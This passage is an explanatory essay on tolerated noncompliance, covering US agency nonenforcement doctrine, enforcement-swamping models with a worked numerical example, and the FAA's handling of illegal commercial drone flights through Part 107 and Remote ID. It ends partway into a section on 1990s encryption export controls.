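# Tolerated noncompliance and how regulators live with rules they cannot enforce

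## What is tolerated noncompliance, and why do regulators stop enforcing a rule?

Tolerated noncompliance occurs when many people break a rule and the body entitled to enforce it knows but mostly does nothing. Street vending is an everyday example. *Forbearance*, by the political scientist Alisha Holland, illustrates it with a photograph from Santa Marta, Colombia, of a police officer who has the power to stop an unlicensed vendor but looks the other way.

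Several new technologies have led to tolerated noncompliance. American businesses flew drones for money while the aviation regulator maintained that this was not allowed. Programmers spread strong encryption around the world despite export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreign nationals. Millions of people copied music over file-sharing networks. The same may happen with some rules on artificial intelligence, particularly those on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may download and run, and those on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. In all of these cases, the reason the authority holds back matters, because an agency short of staff has different options from one that doubts its own rule.

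### What the term covers

Tolerated noncompliance involves many violators, so a police officer who lets one driver off with a warning is showing ordinary leniency. The authority must also know about the violations. If nobody has noticed them, the problem is detection, though the line blurs when officials take care not to look. Some violators may still be punished, and tolerance often comes with selective enforcement, which means punishing a few of many similar violators, by choice or by chance.

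Tolerated noncompliance can look like a grace period or a non-enforcement policy. A grace period is a fixed time in which a rule already binds but the authority does not yet enforce it, and people can use the time to prepare. A non-enforcement policy is an authority's public statement that it will not act on specified violations for a time or under specified conditions. Such a statement may accompany widespread violation, but authorities can also tolerate violations without putting anything in writing. Murray (2025), for example, describes how American prosecutors informally and covertly granted leniency to whole categories of cases, in contexts that tend to reproduce existing hierarchies of race, class and gender.

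Under tolerated noncompliance, a rule still affects conduct because enforcement could resume. This distinguishes it from a dead letter, which remains law but no longer affects conduct. A vendor who fears a raid keeps little stock and does not sign a lease. For the same reason, violators who face almost no punishment today may still lobby hard to change the law.

In other cases no violation occurs, because someone with authority has lifted the duty. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson, 2018) covers waivers and exemptions as well as plain decisions not to prosecute. Congress sometimes goes further and lets an agency deprive a statutory provision of its legal force. Deacon, in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls this "administrative forbearance authority" and distinguishes it from nonenforcement. A company that benefits from forbearance has broken no rule, so it need not fear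 that a later official will enforce the old rule against its past conduct.

### How much room American law leaves

US federal agencies have wide freedom to leave violations alone, and the leading authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Oklahoma and Texas planned to execute prisoners with drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines, had approved only for medical purposes. Prisoners on death row in the two states petitioned the FDA, arguing that this was an unapproved use. They asked it to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA's commissioner refused, writing that the agency's jurisdiction was unclear. The commissioner added that the agency could decline even with clear jurisdiction, because it generally acted against such uses only when it saw a serious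 danger to public health or "a blatant scheme to defraud".

The prisoners sued, lost, won on appeal and then lost in the Supreme Court. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people challenge federal agencies in court, exempts from review any action "committed to agency discretion by law". Justice William Rehnquist's opinion held that judges should presume this exemption covers a refusal to enforce. He reasoned that an agency "generally cannot act against each technical violation of the statute", and that it is better placed than a court to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case suits its policies and whether it has the money. He added that an agency generally coerces nobody when it refuses to act, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which American courts have long left to the executive.

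Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act, as it did in a labour statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate complaints about union elections and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. In a footnote, the Court left open whether the presumption applies when an agency refuses to act solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction, or when it has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it amounts to abdicating its duties. Justice William Brennan joined the opinion on the understanding that courts might still review a pattern of not enforcing clear statutory language, or a refusal to enforce a regulation still in effect.

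Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce like other agency actions, and defer to any agency that was really rationing limited resources. The FDA would have passed his test easily, since the alleged misbranding affected about 200 people. He objected that the majority had used an easy case to make a rule that would also govern harder ones.

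Later practice supports part of that worry. Lanza (2018) writes in *Agency Underenforcement as Reviewable Abdication* that courts and scholars have mostly read the abdication exception to cover only total nonenforcement. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia does review general enforcement policies, but agencies rarely issue them officially. Velikonja adds in *Accountability for Nonenforcement* that agencies can generally defend even large changes in enforcement as reasoned shifts of policy, unless they declare in advance that a whole category of violations will go unpunished. Agencies therefore have a legal reason to keep quiet. An agency that publishes the conditions under which it will hold back tells violators where they stand, but it also gives opponents something to challenge in court. It is much safer from suit if it simply opens fewer cases, though everyone else then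 has to guess what it will tolerate.

Violators may still face lawsuits when an agency does not enforce a rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, a short guide to the ruling, Dowd points out that an agency's inaction does not prevent private parties with legal standing from bringing their own claims.

Private owners of rights tolerate violations too. A copyright owner may know that fans are posting clips and do nothing, which the legal scholar Tim Wu calls tolerated use. She is giving up something of her own, mostly as a business decision, and owes nobody an explanation. She can also make the posting lawful by granting a licence. An agency enforces on behalf of other people, so when it holds back, a neighbour, a victim, or a competitor who obeyed the rule may suffer. This raises the question of what the agency owes to the people whom the rule protects, especially as it usually cannot make the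 conduct lawful without a formal procedure or a new statute.

### Why authorities hold back

Lack of capacity is the most respectable reason for not enforcing a rule. According to Thomas (2024), the standard, pragmatic defence of the state's freedom to choose its targets is based on its practical inability to respond to every violation. This reason is often true, but it is also convenient, because officials who cite it do not have to defend their choice of targets on its merits.

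Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law", and distinguishes it from three other outcomes. If the state is unable to enforce a rule, the result is weak enforcement, and the rule goes unenforced more or less uniformly. If the state is able to enforce the rule and the politicians in charge have no preference against doing so, enforcement follows. If they choose not to enforce it and cannot reverse that choice, they have in effect legalised the conduct. Her American example of forbearance is President Barack Obama's decision in 2012 to suspend the deportation of young people who had come to the country illegally as children. In her account, the immigration authorities had the agents and the budget to deport them, but the president chose not to, in a written order that a successor could reverse.

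Tolerated noncompliance is a broader category than forbearance because it includes authorities that know about violations and cannot stop them. Diagnosing a case still depends mostly on Holland's question of whether the authority has the capacity to enforce, which is hard to answer. She concedes that a government can withdraw resources in order not to enforce, so a shortage of inspectors may itself be a policy. She also notes that states sometimes struggle with routine work but still manage a crackdown, which makes a claim of incapacity hard to test from outside. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, proposed statistical methods for distinguishing politicians who are unable to enforce from those who are unwilling.

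Holland's evidence on political cost comes from Latin American cities. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 percent of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, while only 25 percent thought so of a candidate who planned to enforce it. Holland also collected more than 300 local campaign platforms in Lima and found promises of forbearance throughout the poor districts. A councillor in one of them told her that bringing in the police against a land invasion would show everyone that the mayor was not really fighting for people's needs. Her theory concerns politicians who need the votes of the poor, and the head of a technical agency does not stand for election. But legislators set that agency's budget and hear from the people it targets, and an enforcement campaign against hobbyists or small firms can make more enemies than its results justify.

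Sympathy with violators is hard to separate from political calculation. Some politicians say openly that certain laws should not apply in full to poor or vulnerable people, and they may both believe this and benefit politically from saying it. The rich also receive this kind of indulgence. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Holland gives unpaid taxes as an example.

Regulators who are lenient out of sympathy for a violator can neglect the people the violation harms. The legal scholar Alexandra Natapoff (2006), in *Underenforcement*, defines underenforcement as a weak official response to both lawbreaking and victimisation. She argues that when the state selectively declines to enforce the law, it takes part in contests over resources, power and legitimacy, and the people who cannot command its full support lose. She adds that underenforcement and heavy-handed policing often occur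 together. Tuerkheimer (2016), in *Underenforcement as Unequal Protection*, applies the idea to rape and documents pervasive bias in police decisions not to investigate. In her view, under-policing tends to come from undervaluing a type of harm, the people who suffer it, or both.

Holland and Natapoff describe similar behaviour by officials but judge it very differently, mostly because the harm falls on different people. When the police ignore a vendor, someone poor earns a living and pedestrians lose some pavement, but when they ignore a rape, the victim loses the protection that the law exists to give her. Anyone who argues that a case of tolerance is benign therefore has to say who it harms, not just that the violators are sympathetic.

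Doubt about a rule's legal basis gives an agency another reason to hold off on enforcing it. The FDA's commissioner gave this reason in *Heckler*, describing the case law on unapproved uses as far from uniform. If an agency in this position prosecutes, it risks more than losing one case, because a court may rule that it never had the power it claimed. Leaving violators alone lets the agency keep claiming that power, which may still deter cautious people.

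A regulator may also hold off on enforcement to see how a new technology works in practice before deciding how to treat it. A rule written for older machines may fit new ones badly, and an agency that enforces it strictly never learns how the new ones perform in use. But the number of violators may grow while the agency waits, and past a certain number it can no longer easily start enforcing the rule.

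### When violators outnumber the cases

The economist Gary Becker's work on crime, from 1968, treats the decision to break a rule as a gamble. A person violates when the gain *b* exceeds the chance of punishment *p* times the size of the punishment *F*:

*b* > *p* × *F*

Someone who gains 50 by breaking a rule, and who would pay a fine of 500 if caught, will break it as long as the chance of punishment is below 10 percent. An authority can deter that person by raising the fine or the chance of punishment.

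The condition treats *p* as given, which is true for one person deciding alone. But an authority with a fixed staff can handle only so many cases, so each additional violator lowers the risk for all the others. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, called this enforcement swamping. At the extreme, violations so outnumber the cases the authority can handle that each violator's risk becomes negligible. That low risk keeps violations common, which in turn keeps the risk low.

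Kleiman uses the example of a car park. A thousand commuters can pay $10 to park legally or take free spaces meant for shoppers and risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each commuter has a one in ten chance of a ticket and an expected fine of $3, so nobody has a reason to pay the $10. If everyone parks legally, a lone offender is sure to get a ticket, so nobody has a reason to stop paying. Either outcome can occur with the same commuters, fine and attendant, and each is stable once it exists. Kleiman calls them the Boston and Minneapolis equilibria.

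Commuters in that example all face the same $10 choice. Regulated businesses vary more, so suppose instead that there are 1,000 operators whose gains from violating run evenly from 0 to 100. The fine is 500, and the authority can punish 40 violators a year. If *V* operators violate, each faces a risk of 40/*V* (or certainty, when *V* is 40 or fewer) and an expected fine of 500 × 40/*V*, which is 20,000/*V*. There are ten operators for every unit of gain, so the number who find violation worthwhile is 1,000 − 10 × 20,000/*V*. The situation sustains itself when that number equals the number already violating:

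*V* = 1,000 − 200,000/*V*

*V*² − 1,000*V* + 200,000 = 0

*V* = 500 ± √50,000, or about 276 and 724

Having no violators is also a stable outcome, because the first operator to break the rule would certainly be fined 500 and would gain at most 100. Nobody gains by violating as long as there are fewer than 200 violators, since the expected fine is then above 100.

We can see that the equation's two solutions behave differently by starting from various numbers of violators and working out how many operators would want to violate at the resulting risk.

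| Violators now | Chance of punishment | Expected fine | Operators who would gain by violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 200 | 0 |
| 250 | 16% | 80 | 200 |
| about 276 | 14.5% | 72 | about 276 |
| 300 | 13.3% | 67 | 333 |
| 500 | 8% | 40 | 600 |
| about 724 | 5.5% | 28 | about 724 |
| 900 | 4.4% | 22 | 778 |

The number of violators rises from 500 or falls from 900 until it reaches 724, where it stays. It can also hold steady at 276, but that is a tipping point, and any change moves it further away. With 250 violators, only 200 operators still find violation worthwhile, and the following year none do. With 300, another 33 join, which lowers the risk for each violator and brings in more. The authority's 40 cases a year are more than enough to end violations when the number is below 276, but above that they achieve little beyond costing 40 operators 500 each.

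More capacity changes the picture abruptly. With room for *C* cases a year the equation becomes *V*² − 1,000*V* + 5,000*C* = 0, which has no solution once *C* exceeds 50. At exactly 50 the two balance points merge at 500 violators. Above that the high-violation state no longer exists, and the only place left to settle is zero. (With capacity stuck at 40, a fine above 625 would do the same.)

The extra capacity need not be permanent. Suppose the authority raises its capacity to 60 cases and operators respond each year to the previous year's risk. Violators fall from 724 to 586, then 488, 385 and 221. After four years the authority can return to 40 cases, because 221 is below the tipping point and the number will keep falling. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer proved a general version of this. Kleiman wrote in a 2009 blog post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, that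 added capacity can lower both the violation rate and the amount of punishment handed out, and that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect.

An authority can lose control of violations when it cannot add cases as they rise. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, find that multiple equilibria arise naturally when the enforcer chooses its resources beforehand and cannot expand them afterwards. An agency that could hire inspectors as fast as violators appeared would never lose control in this way. Few agencies can hire that fast, and a cheap new product may make a violation possible for thousands of people in a single season.

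Regulators who wait to see how a new technology develops therefore risk making the rule harder to enforce later. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, show that when the rewards of illicit trade rise, enforcement has more effect before the market has grown than after. In the example, an agency that waits while the number of violators rises from 100 to 250 can still bring it back down with its existing staff and budget, but not if it waits until there are 350.

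### Aiming the same effort

An authority that cannot expand can still improve compliance by concentrating its enforcement instead of spreading it evenly. Kleiman's attendant could start at the front of the car park every morning and ticket each illegally parked car until the tickets ran out. Commuters who park in front would learn that they are certain to get a ticket, and some would begin to pay. Each car no longer parked illegally would free a ticket for one further back, until the zone of certain punishment covered the whole car park. A sign announcing the zone would speed this up, and a warning the day before would work even better.

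The 40 cases work in the same way. Suppose the authority names 150 operators, picked without regard to how much they gain, and announces that it will use its existing capacity on violators from that list before anyone else. Even if all 150 defied it, the cases would be spread over only those 150, so each would face a risk of 40 in 150 and an expected fine of 133, which is more than any of them can gain. They therefore comply without the authority using any of its cases on them. It then adds another 150 names, who face the same calculation. Once these 300 operators comply, the remaining 700 can no longer sustain a high-violation state, and ordinary thin enforcement reduces their violations within several years.

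All of this depends on people hearing the threat and believing it. If operators don't know about the list, it won't deter them until the fines arrive. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of policing programmes that use this logic against violent offenders, describes direct and explicit communication with the targets as a key element. Kleiman warns against bluffing for the same reason. If an agency announces zero tolerance for all 1,000 operators when it can punish only 40, the bluff may work once, but operators who test the threat and go unpunished will discount the agency's next one, and perhaps the threats of other agencies too.

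Singling out 150 businesses when many others are doing the same thing raises a fairness objection that cannot be resolved by the arithmetic. An agency can weaken the objection by choosing targets on a ground it is willing to defend in public, such as size or danger.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The operators in the example have no conscience, but real people often obey rules that nobody enforces, because they think the rule is sensible or accept the authority's right to make it. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2025) stresses that behaviour follows the risk people perceive, which may differ from the risk they run. He also argues that other approaches can be at least as powerful as deterrence, at lower cost. If a few hundred of the 1,000 operators would comply anyway, the high-violation state may never form. But where people regard a rule as foolish or illegitimate,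 a crackdown may make them more opposed to it, and open violation by respectable businesses may persuade others that the rule no longer counts.

Kleiman himself assumes that people care about consequences but are imperfectly rational, noticing changes in risk late and giving too little weight to distant or unlikely punishments. He therefore prefers swift, predictable penalties to rare, severe ones, even where *p* × *F* is the same. Because people are slow to notice changes in risk, a surge of enforcement can look like a failure for some time before it works, and an agency may give up too early.

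The example also treats the operators as 1,000 separate targets. In practice, many operators may depend on one chokepoint, a party or object that the agency can reach, such as a manufacturer, a host or a payment firm. If the agency can act there, it may not need to deter the operators themselves.

The example's largest omission is that some violations do more harm than others. If 50 of the 724 violators cause nearly all the damage, an authority that can bring 40 cases a year is in a much better position than if all 724 were equally harmful, and eliminating violations may not be worth the effort. *Strategic Enforcement*, a law review article, develops the point with speeding drivers. When the police pursue only the worst offenders, each driver has a reason to slow down enough not to be among them, and speeds fall until drivers reach a common speed that they are collectively unwilling to lower.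 The police leave drivers alone at that speed, although it is still above the limit. The result is tolerated noncompliance without the most dangerous driving.

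## How did the United States come to permit the commercial drone flights it had banned?

From 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, maintained that nobody could fly a drone for business without its specific approval. It almost never gave that approval, and many businesses flew without it. By March 2014 the agency had fined just one commercial operator. Two years later it issued a rule that made most routine commercial flights legal.

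### A circular and a policy notice

In June 1981, the FAA issued *Model Aircraft Operating Standards*, a one-page advisory circular of voluntary safety standards. The agency asked hobbyists to fly below 400 feet, keep away from populated areas and full-sized aircraft, and notify the airport when flying within three miles of one. The circular did not mention flying for money.

Some companies treated the 1981 circular as permission for commercial flights. The FAA rejected that reading in *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*, a policy notice published on 13 February 2007. The policy required everyone who flew an unmanned aircraft to have specific authority. Public bodies could apply for a certificate, and hobbyists could rely on the circular. A business needed an airworthiness certificate, as it would for any other aircraft, but the FAA was issuing only experimental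 ones, for purposes such as research and crew training. It had issued five, and their holders could not fly for payment, so a wedding photographer with a small drone had no approval to apply for.

The agency already suspected that the smallest drones might not need such certificates. In the same notice, it announced a review of whether to create a category with lighter rules for aircraft that were small, slow and within the operator's sight. It planned to propose a rule for small drones by 2011 but had not done so by early 2014.

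In the meantime, the legality of a flight depended on its purpose. Paul McDuffee, a vice president of the drone maker Insitu, gave an example in *US lags as commercial drones take off around globe* (Lowy, 2014). Anyone could buy a small remote-controlled helicopter and fly it freely, but a person who photographed a neighbour's roof with it and sold the neighbour the pictures was in business and came under the ban, even though a hobbyist could legally make the same flight with the same aircraft. Sean Cassidy of the Air Line Pilots Association defended the distinction, arguing that economic pressure would make businesses less willing than hobbyists to respect safety limits.

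### Seven years of open violation

Many of the violators operated openly. According to the Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, film crews had used drones on *The Wolf of Wall Street*, and other businesses used them to inspect oilfield equipment, map farmland and photograph houses for sale. "We don't get our pop flies cleared either," a Washington Nationals official told Lowy about the drone the baseball team had flown over its players for publicity pictures.

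Nobody had a reliable count of the people flying drones commercially despite the ban. Greg Utton, an Arizona photographer, guessed in Claims Journal's *Commercial Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Growing* (2014) that thousands of people around the country were taking pictures with drones. Patrick Egan, who organised a drone trade show, told the Press Herald that tens of thousands were using small drones, "whether legal or not", so his figure includes hobbyists. Both men wanted looser rules, which gave them some reason to guess high.

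The enforcement figures are firmer. In the 13 months to July 2013, the FAA took 17 enforcement actions over illegal drone use, not counting informal steps such as phone calls. It also sent letters telling operators to stop. *FOIA Response Reveals FAA Routinely Misrepresents the Law* (2014), a post by a critic of the agency on the hobbyist website DIY Drones, reproduced 17 of these letters from 2012 and 2013, which the critic had obtained through a freedom of information request. All 17 used the same template, and most went to aerial photographers who had recently appeared in the news or advertised online.

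This pattern reflects how the FAA found violators, mostly through complaints and news stories. The agency sent one letter to Beat Copter, an aerial photography company, after someone complained about its website. Its co-owner, Dale Slear, said in Fox News' *Illegal drone business thrives in US* that he had known the flights might not be legal, but had seen other companies flying and wondered why his could not. A competitor could avoid a similar letter by advertising less, even if it flew no more safely.

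Doug Davis, who had run the FAA's unmanned aircraft office in the mid-2000s, told the Press Herald that "there is no way to patrol it". The agency had built its enforcement around airports and trained pilots, but anyone could launch a drone from a car park. Even if only 2,000 businesses flew illegally between 2007 and early 2014, fewer than Utton's account suggests, the single $10,000 fine averages $5 per business over the whole period. An operator who filmed for television told the newspaper that a drone system costing a few thousand dollars could replace equipment costing tens of thousands. Enforcement swamping happened easily because the FAA had very little capacity to begin with.

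Tolerated flights also injured people. In August 2013 a drone filming a bull run at a Virginia racetrack went out of control and fell into the grandstand, bruising Eileen Peskoff and two friends. The FAA explained the rules to the operator and to the hobby shop that employed him, and the shop's owner agreed to train customers. More than six months later the agency was still considering whether to do anything else.

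### The Pirker case

The one fine went to Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot. He contested it before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties. The board set out the allegations in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). According to the FAA, Pirker flew a Ritewing Zephyr around the University of Virginia on 17 October 2011, at heights between 10 and 1,500 feet. He allegedly flew it through a tunnel with moving vehicles inside, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge it. A client was paying him for photographs and video of the campus and its medical centre.

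In June 2013 the FAA ordered Pirker to pay $10,000. It charged him under a general rule that forbids operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly in a way that endangers life or property. Pirker replied that his machine was a model aircraft and that no binding rule applied to model aircraft.

Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge, agreed with him and dismissed the case on 6 March 2014. Law360's *Ruling on Drone Regulation is Only Minor Setback for FAA* (2014) explains his reasoning. For decades the FAA had treated model aircraft separately from other aircraft and asked their operators only for voluntary compliance. If every flying device were an aircraft, Geraghty wrote, the regulations would cover someone who threw a paper plane. He also held that the 2007 notice could not bind the public, because the FAA had not followed rulemaking procedure. The agency appealed the next day,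 which suspended the ruling, so businesses that took it as permission to fly were mistaken.

The full board reversed Geraghty on 17 November 2014. Federal law defines an aircraft as any contrivance used to fly in the air, and the NTSB found no exception for models or for machines without a pilot on board. The FAA might exclude model aircraft "in a practical sense" by not charging their operators, but the regulations still applied to them. The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly, but the hearing never took place. On 16 January 2015 Pirker agreed to pay $1,100 without admitting guilt, as the law firm Thompson Coburn reported in *FAA settles trail-blazing drone case for $1,100* (2015).

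The FAA's letters told businesses that unauthorised commercial flight was a violation, but in a filing in Pirker's case, which the DIY Drones post quotes, the agency conceded that the policies in the 1981 circular and the 2007 notice "are not mandatory". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to impose a new duty on the public normally has to propose a rule, take comments and issue a final version. The FAA had not done this for commercial drones, so it had to rely on older regulations. The charge of recklessness suited Pirker's alleged flight, but it would have been a poor fit for a photographer who carefully hovered a drone over an empty house.

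The FAA's better argument was that a drone is an aircraft, so the ordinary requirements for aircraft and pilots applied to it regardless of the notice. The board's definition supported this, but the board ruled only on reckless flying, and the settlement ended the case before any court could consider the rest. For seven years the ban had deterred cautious companies, although no tribunal had confirmed its legal basis. *Heckler v. Chaney*, which protects an agency's decision not to enforce a duty, does not help an agency enforce one it may never have created.

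### How the law caught up

Before Pirker received his penalty, Congress had passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, which directed the agency to plan for drones in the national airspace and to issue a rule for small ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) that the act also barred the FAA from making new rules for drones flown strictly for recreation under the safety guidelines of a national hobby organisation. The FAA could still act against hobbyists who endangered other aircraft.

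Section 333 of the same Act let the FAA exempt commercial operators one at a time until a general rule was ready. As of August 2014, only one commercial operation, by ConocoPhillips in Alaska, had ever met the agency's criteria, according to Fortune (2014). The agency granted the first exemptions the following month. By December 2016 it had granted more than 5,500, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's report *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). Each exemption came with conditions, but the FAA did not check that recipients understood or followed them, according to AIN's *IG Faults FAA Oversight of Commercial Drone Exemptions* (2016).

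In 2015 the FAA required nearly all owners of small drones to register, including hobbyists. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued, and in 2017 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held in *Taylor v. Huerta* that the 2012 carve-out prevented the agency from requiring hobbyists to register. Congress restored the requirement later that year. In 2018 it also replaced the carve-out with a narrower one that required hobbyists to stay below 400 feet, which made the voluntary ceiling of 1981 compulsory.

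On 21 June 2016, the FAA announced its general rule for small drones, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), usually known as Part 107, which took effect on 29 August. Businesses could now fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without an airworthiness certificate or an individual exemption, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Issues Major New Rules Permitting Commercial Use of Drones* (2016). In 2012, the FAA had required a traditional pilot's certificate, which takes many hours in the cockpit of an aeroplane. Under Part 107, the person flying only had to be at least 16 and either hold a new remote pilot certificate or work under someone who did, according to Ravich's *Commercial UAS and Part 107*.

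Part 107 therefore allowed much of what businesses had been doing illegally, such as photographing houses, filming scenes, surveying crops and inspecting equipment, provided that a certified pilot flew the drone. Businesses still needed a waiver to fly at night, over people or beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) later allowed routine flights at night and over people under certain conditions.

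### Did tolerance produce the rule?

Pirker's company said his case had "spurred the regulators to open new paths" to approval, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *First drone operator fined by the FAA settles for $1,100* (2015). The dates are consistent with this, since the exemptions began six months after Geraghty's ruling. Some drone users also broke the ban with a political aim. In the discussion below the DIY Drones post, one argued that before the final rule appeared, the community should build an industry too big for the FAA to squash. The industry's trade association made a milder version of the argument, warning that the longer the agency took, the harder small drones would be to regulate.

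In 2007, years before cheap camera drones became common, the FAA was considering a category with lighter rules for small drones flown within sight. Congress ordered the agency to write a rule in 2012, before it had fined anyone. The drone industry and some members of Congress also had an economic motive, because businesses abroad were already using drones. Farmers in Japan had used unmanned helicopters to spray crops for 20 years, and British energy companies were inspecting oil platforms with drones.

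The content of Part 107 also suggests that the FAA modeled the rule directly on flights it had approved rather than on illegal ones. The law firm Cooley observed in *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016) that the rule's operating conditions were little more liberal than those the FAA had already accepted in individual exemptions, and JD Supra (2016) similarly described the rule as largely tracking them. The FAA had written those earlier conditions for operators who applied for permission, although many of them may have flown illegally first.

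On this evidence, some permissive rule would probably have come anyway, and the violations mostly added urgency. They also made it less realistic to keep requiring a traditional pilot's certificate from thousands of photographers who had managed without one. The case for waiting to learn is weaker than it looks, because an agency can learn from tolerated flights only if it records what happens on them, and the FAA mostly did not.

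### What the FAA knew about compliance

Penalties remained rare as the number of drones grew. In 2016 the FAA released records of its drone cases to the news site Motherboard, and the aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht analysed 23 of them in sUAS News' *Twenty Three Drone Operator Prosecutions by the FAA* (2016). Only four involved commercial flights. Many of the 23 involved flights in the busy controlled airspace around major airports, and the FAA very readily added a charge of careless or reckless flying. It cited none of the rules that a section 333 exemption typically waived, such as those on pilots' qualifications and maintenance. The release was incomplete, but it suggests the agency chose its cases mainly for danger and cared much less about whether a flight was commercial.

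DroneLife compared the two dozen penalties with an estimated one million drones sold in the previous year. The comparison shows how limited the FAA's enforcement was relative to the number of drones, but not how likely a violator was to be punished, since many buyers were hobbyists who flew legally.

From 2015 the FAA officially preferred to educate violators where it could. According to GAO, inspectors logged about 5,500 drone "occurrences" in the three years from October 2015, a category that covers ordinary enquiries as well as reports of unsafe flying. They completed about 470 compliance actions, such as counselling or extra training, and 98 enforcement actions. The enforcement actions comprised 51 civil penalties, ranging from $250 to $55,000, 44 administrative measures, such as warning notices, and three that suspended or revoked pilots' certificates. The FAA estimated that the country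 had 1.5 million small drones in 2018.

The effort varied widely among the FAA's 78 district offices. In those three years, 47 of them took five or fewer compliance actions, while the busiest took 59. Staff at the busiest office said that their managers had made drones a priority several years earlier and had built relationships with the local police. The low numbers elsewhere were thus partly a matter of choice, though every office had the same trouble finding out who was flying. Most inspectors could do little with a pilot's report of a drone near an airport, because it rarely identified the operator.

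Legal operators helped the FAA find violators. Inspectors at one office told GAO that registered drone businesses had reported competitors who were photographing property without complying with Part 107, and that inspectors could open investigations based on these reports. During the ban, most such businesses were violating it themselves and had little reason to contact the FAA.

The FAA defended its emphasis on education by citing a manual review of a few hundred cases in which it had identified the operator. Most of those operators had broken the rules unknowingly, which is a reason to educate them. But the review left out the operators the FAA had failed to identify, and people who knowingly break a rule have more reason to avoid being found.

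Better data might have settled the matter. The FAA's main database recorded inspectors' tasks but had no field for the cause of a violation or the type of aircraft, so staff had to search for drone cases by keyword. Pilots reported many drone sightings, but these were unreliable because nobody could confirm that the object was a drone or that its operator was breaking a rule. The FAA knew how many penalties it had imposed but not what share of flights were illegal or whether that share was rising. It did point out that there had been no reported deaths and very few reported injuries involving small drones since Part 107. After GAO's criticism, the agency began using enforcement and surveillance data to direct its inspections, as GAO confirmed in 2020.

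### Remote ID and the move to manufacturers

The FAA introduced Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate", to address anonymous flying. A drone with Remote ID broadcasts its identity and location by a radio signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which people nearby can receive on a phone or other device. GAO's *Drones* (2024) explains that the FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet, but dropped this from the final rule of January 2021 because of practical difficulties. Operators can comply by flying a drone with a built-in transmitter, attaching a separate broadcast module, or staying within a designated area where neither is necessary.

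Because the transmitter is built in, regulators can enforce the rule through manufacturers, and most people who buy a new drone will comply without making any decision. For older drones, compliance still depends on the owner fitting a module.

Drone operators had to comply with the FAA's remote identification rule from September 2023, but the agency announced that it would hold back enforcement until March 2024 because broadcast modules were hard to obtain. It had also published an enforcement policy for manufacturers in September 2022. Both were non-enforcement policies, unlike the agency's earlier treatment of commercial flights.

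The signal is of little use unless someone on the ground reads it. For its 2024 report, GAO contacted state, local and tribal police and found that they knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. GAO spoke to only 23 police and drone organisations and did not choose them to be representative, but the FAA accepted its recommendations. The FAA also had no timetable for a system that would connect a broadcast signal to the owner's registration details, so an officer might receive a drone's number and still have to wait to learn who owned it.

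The FAA had built that system by January 2026, five years after the final rule, and in March it showed police at a conference how to look up registration data, according to GAO. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own application for police by August 2025, but had not told GAO whether it had done so.

Companies need to fly drones beyond the operator's sight for most deliveries, but there was still no general rule for such flights. The FAA reopened its draft rule for comment in February 2026 and told GAO in May that the final version was forthcoming. Congress had raised the maximum penalty for drone operators to $75,000 per violation in 2024.

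In December 2025 another regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The commission has to authorise radio equipment before companies can sell it in the United States, so the listing blocked new foreign models from the American market. Shops could still sell models that the commission had already authorised, and owners could keep flying their drones. The FAA had estimated that the country had about 2.4 million drones, including American-made ones, at the end of 2022.

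## What happened when encryption spread despite US export controls?

For most of the 1990s, Americans needed a government licence to send strong encryption software abroad. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program released in 1991, spread around the world anyway. Federal authorities investigated its author for about three years but charged nobody. Software companies, which had more to lose, sold foreign customers weakened versions of their products. In 2000 the government dropped most of the licence requirements and let programmers publish free encryption code online as long as they notified it by email.

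### Keys, key length and the Munitions List

Encryption turns a readable message into a scrambled one. The Sixth Circuit explained in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that most encryption uses an algorithm, which is a mathematical procedure, and a key that acts as a password. Someone who has the algorithm but not the key can try every possible key until the message becomes readable. A key is stored as a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. The table shows how long a machine that tests a billion keys a second would take to try them all.

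| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | about 18 quintillion | 585 years |
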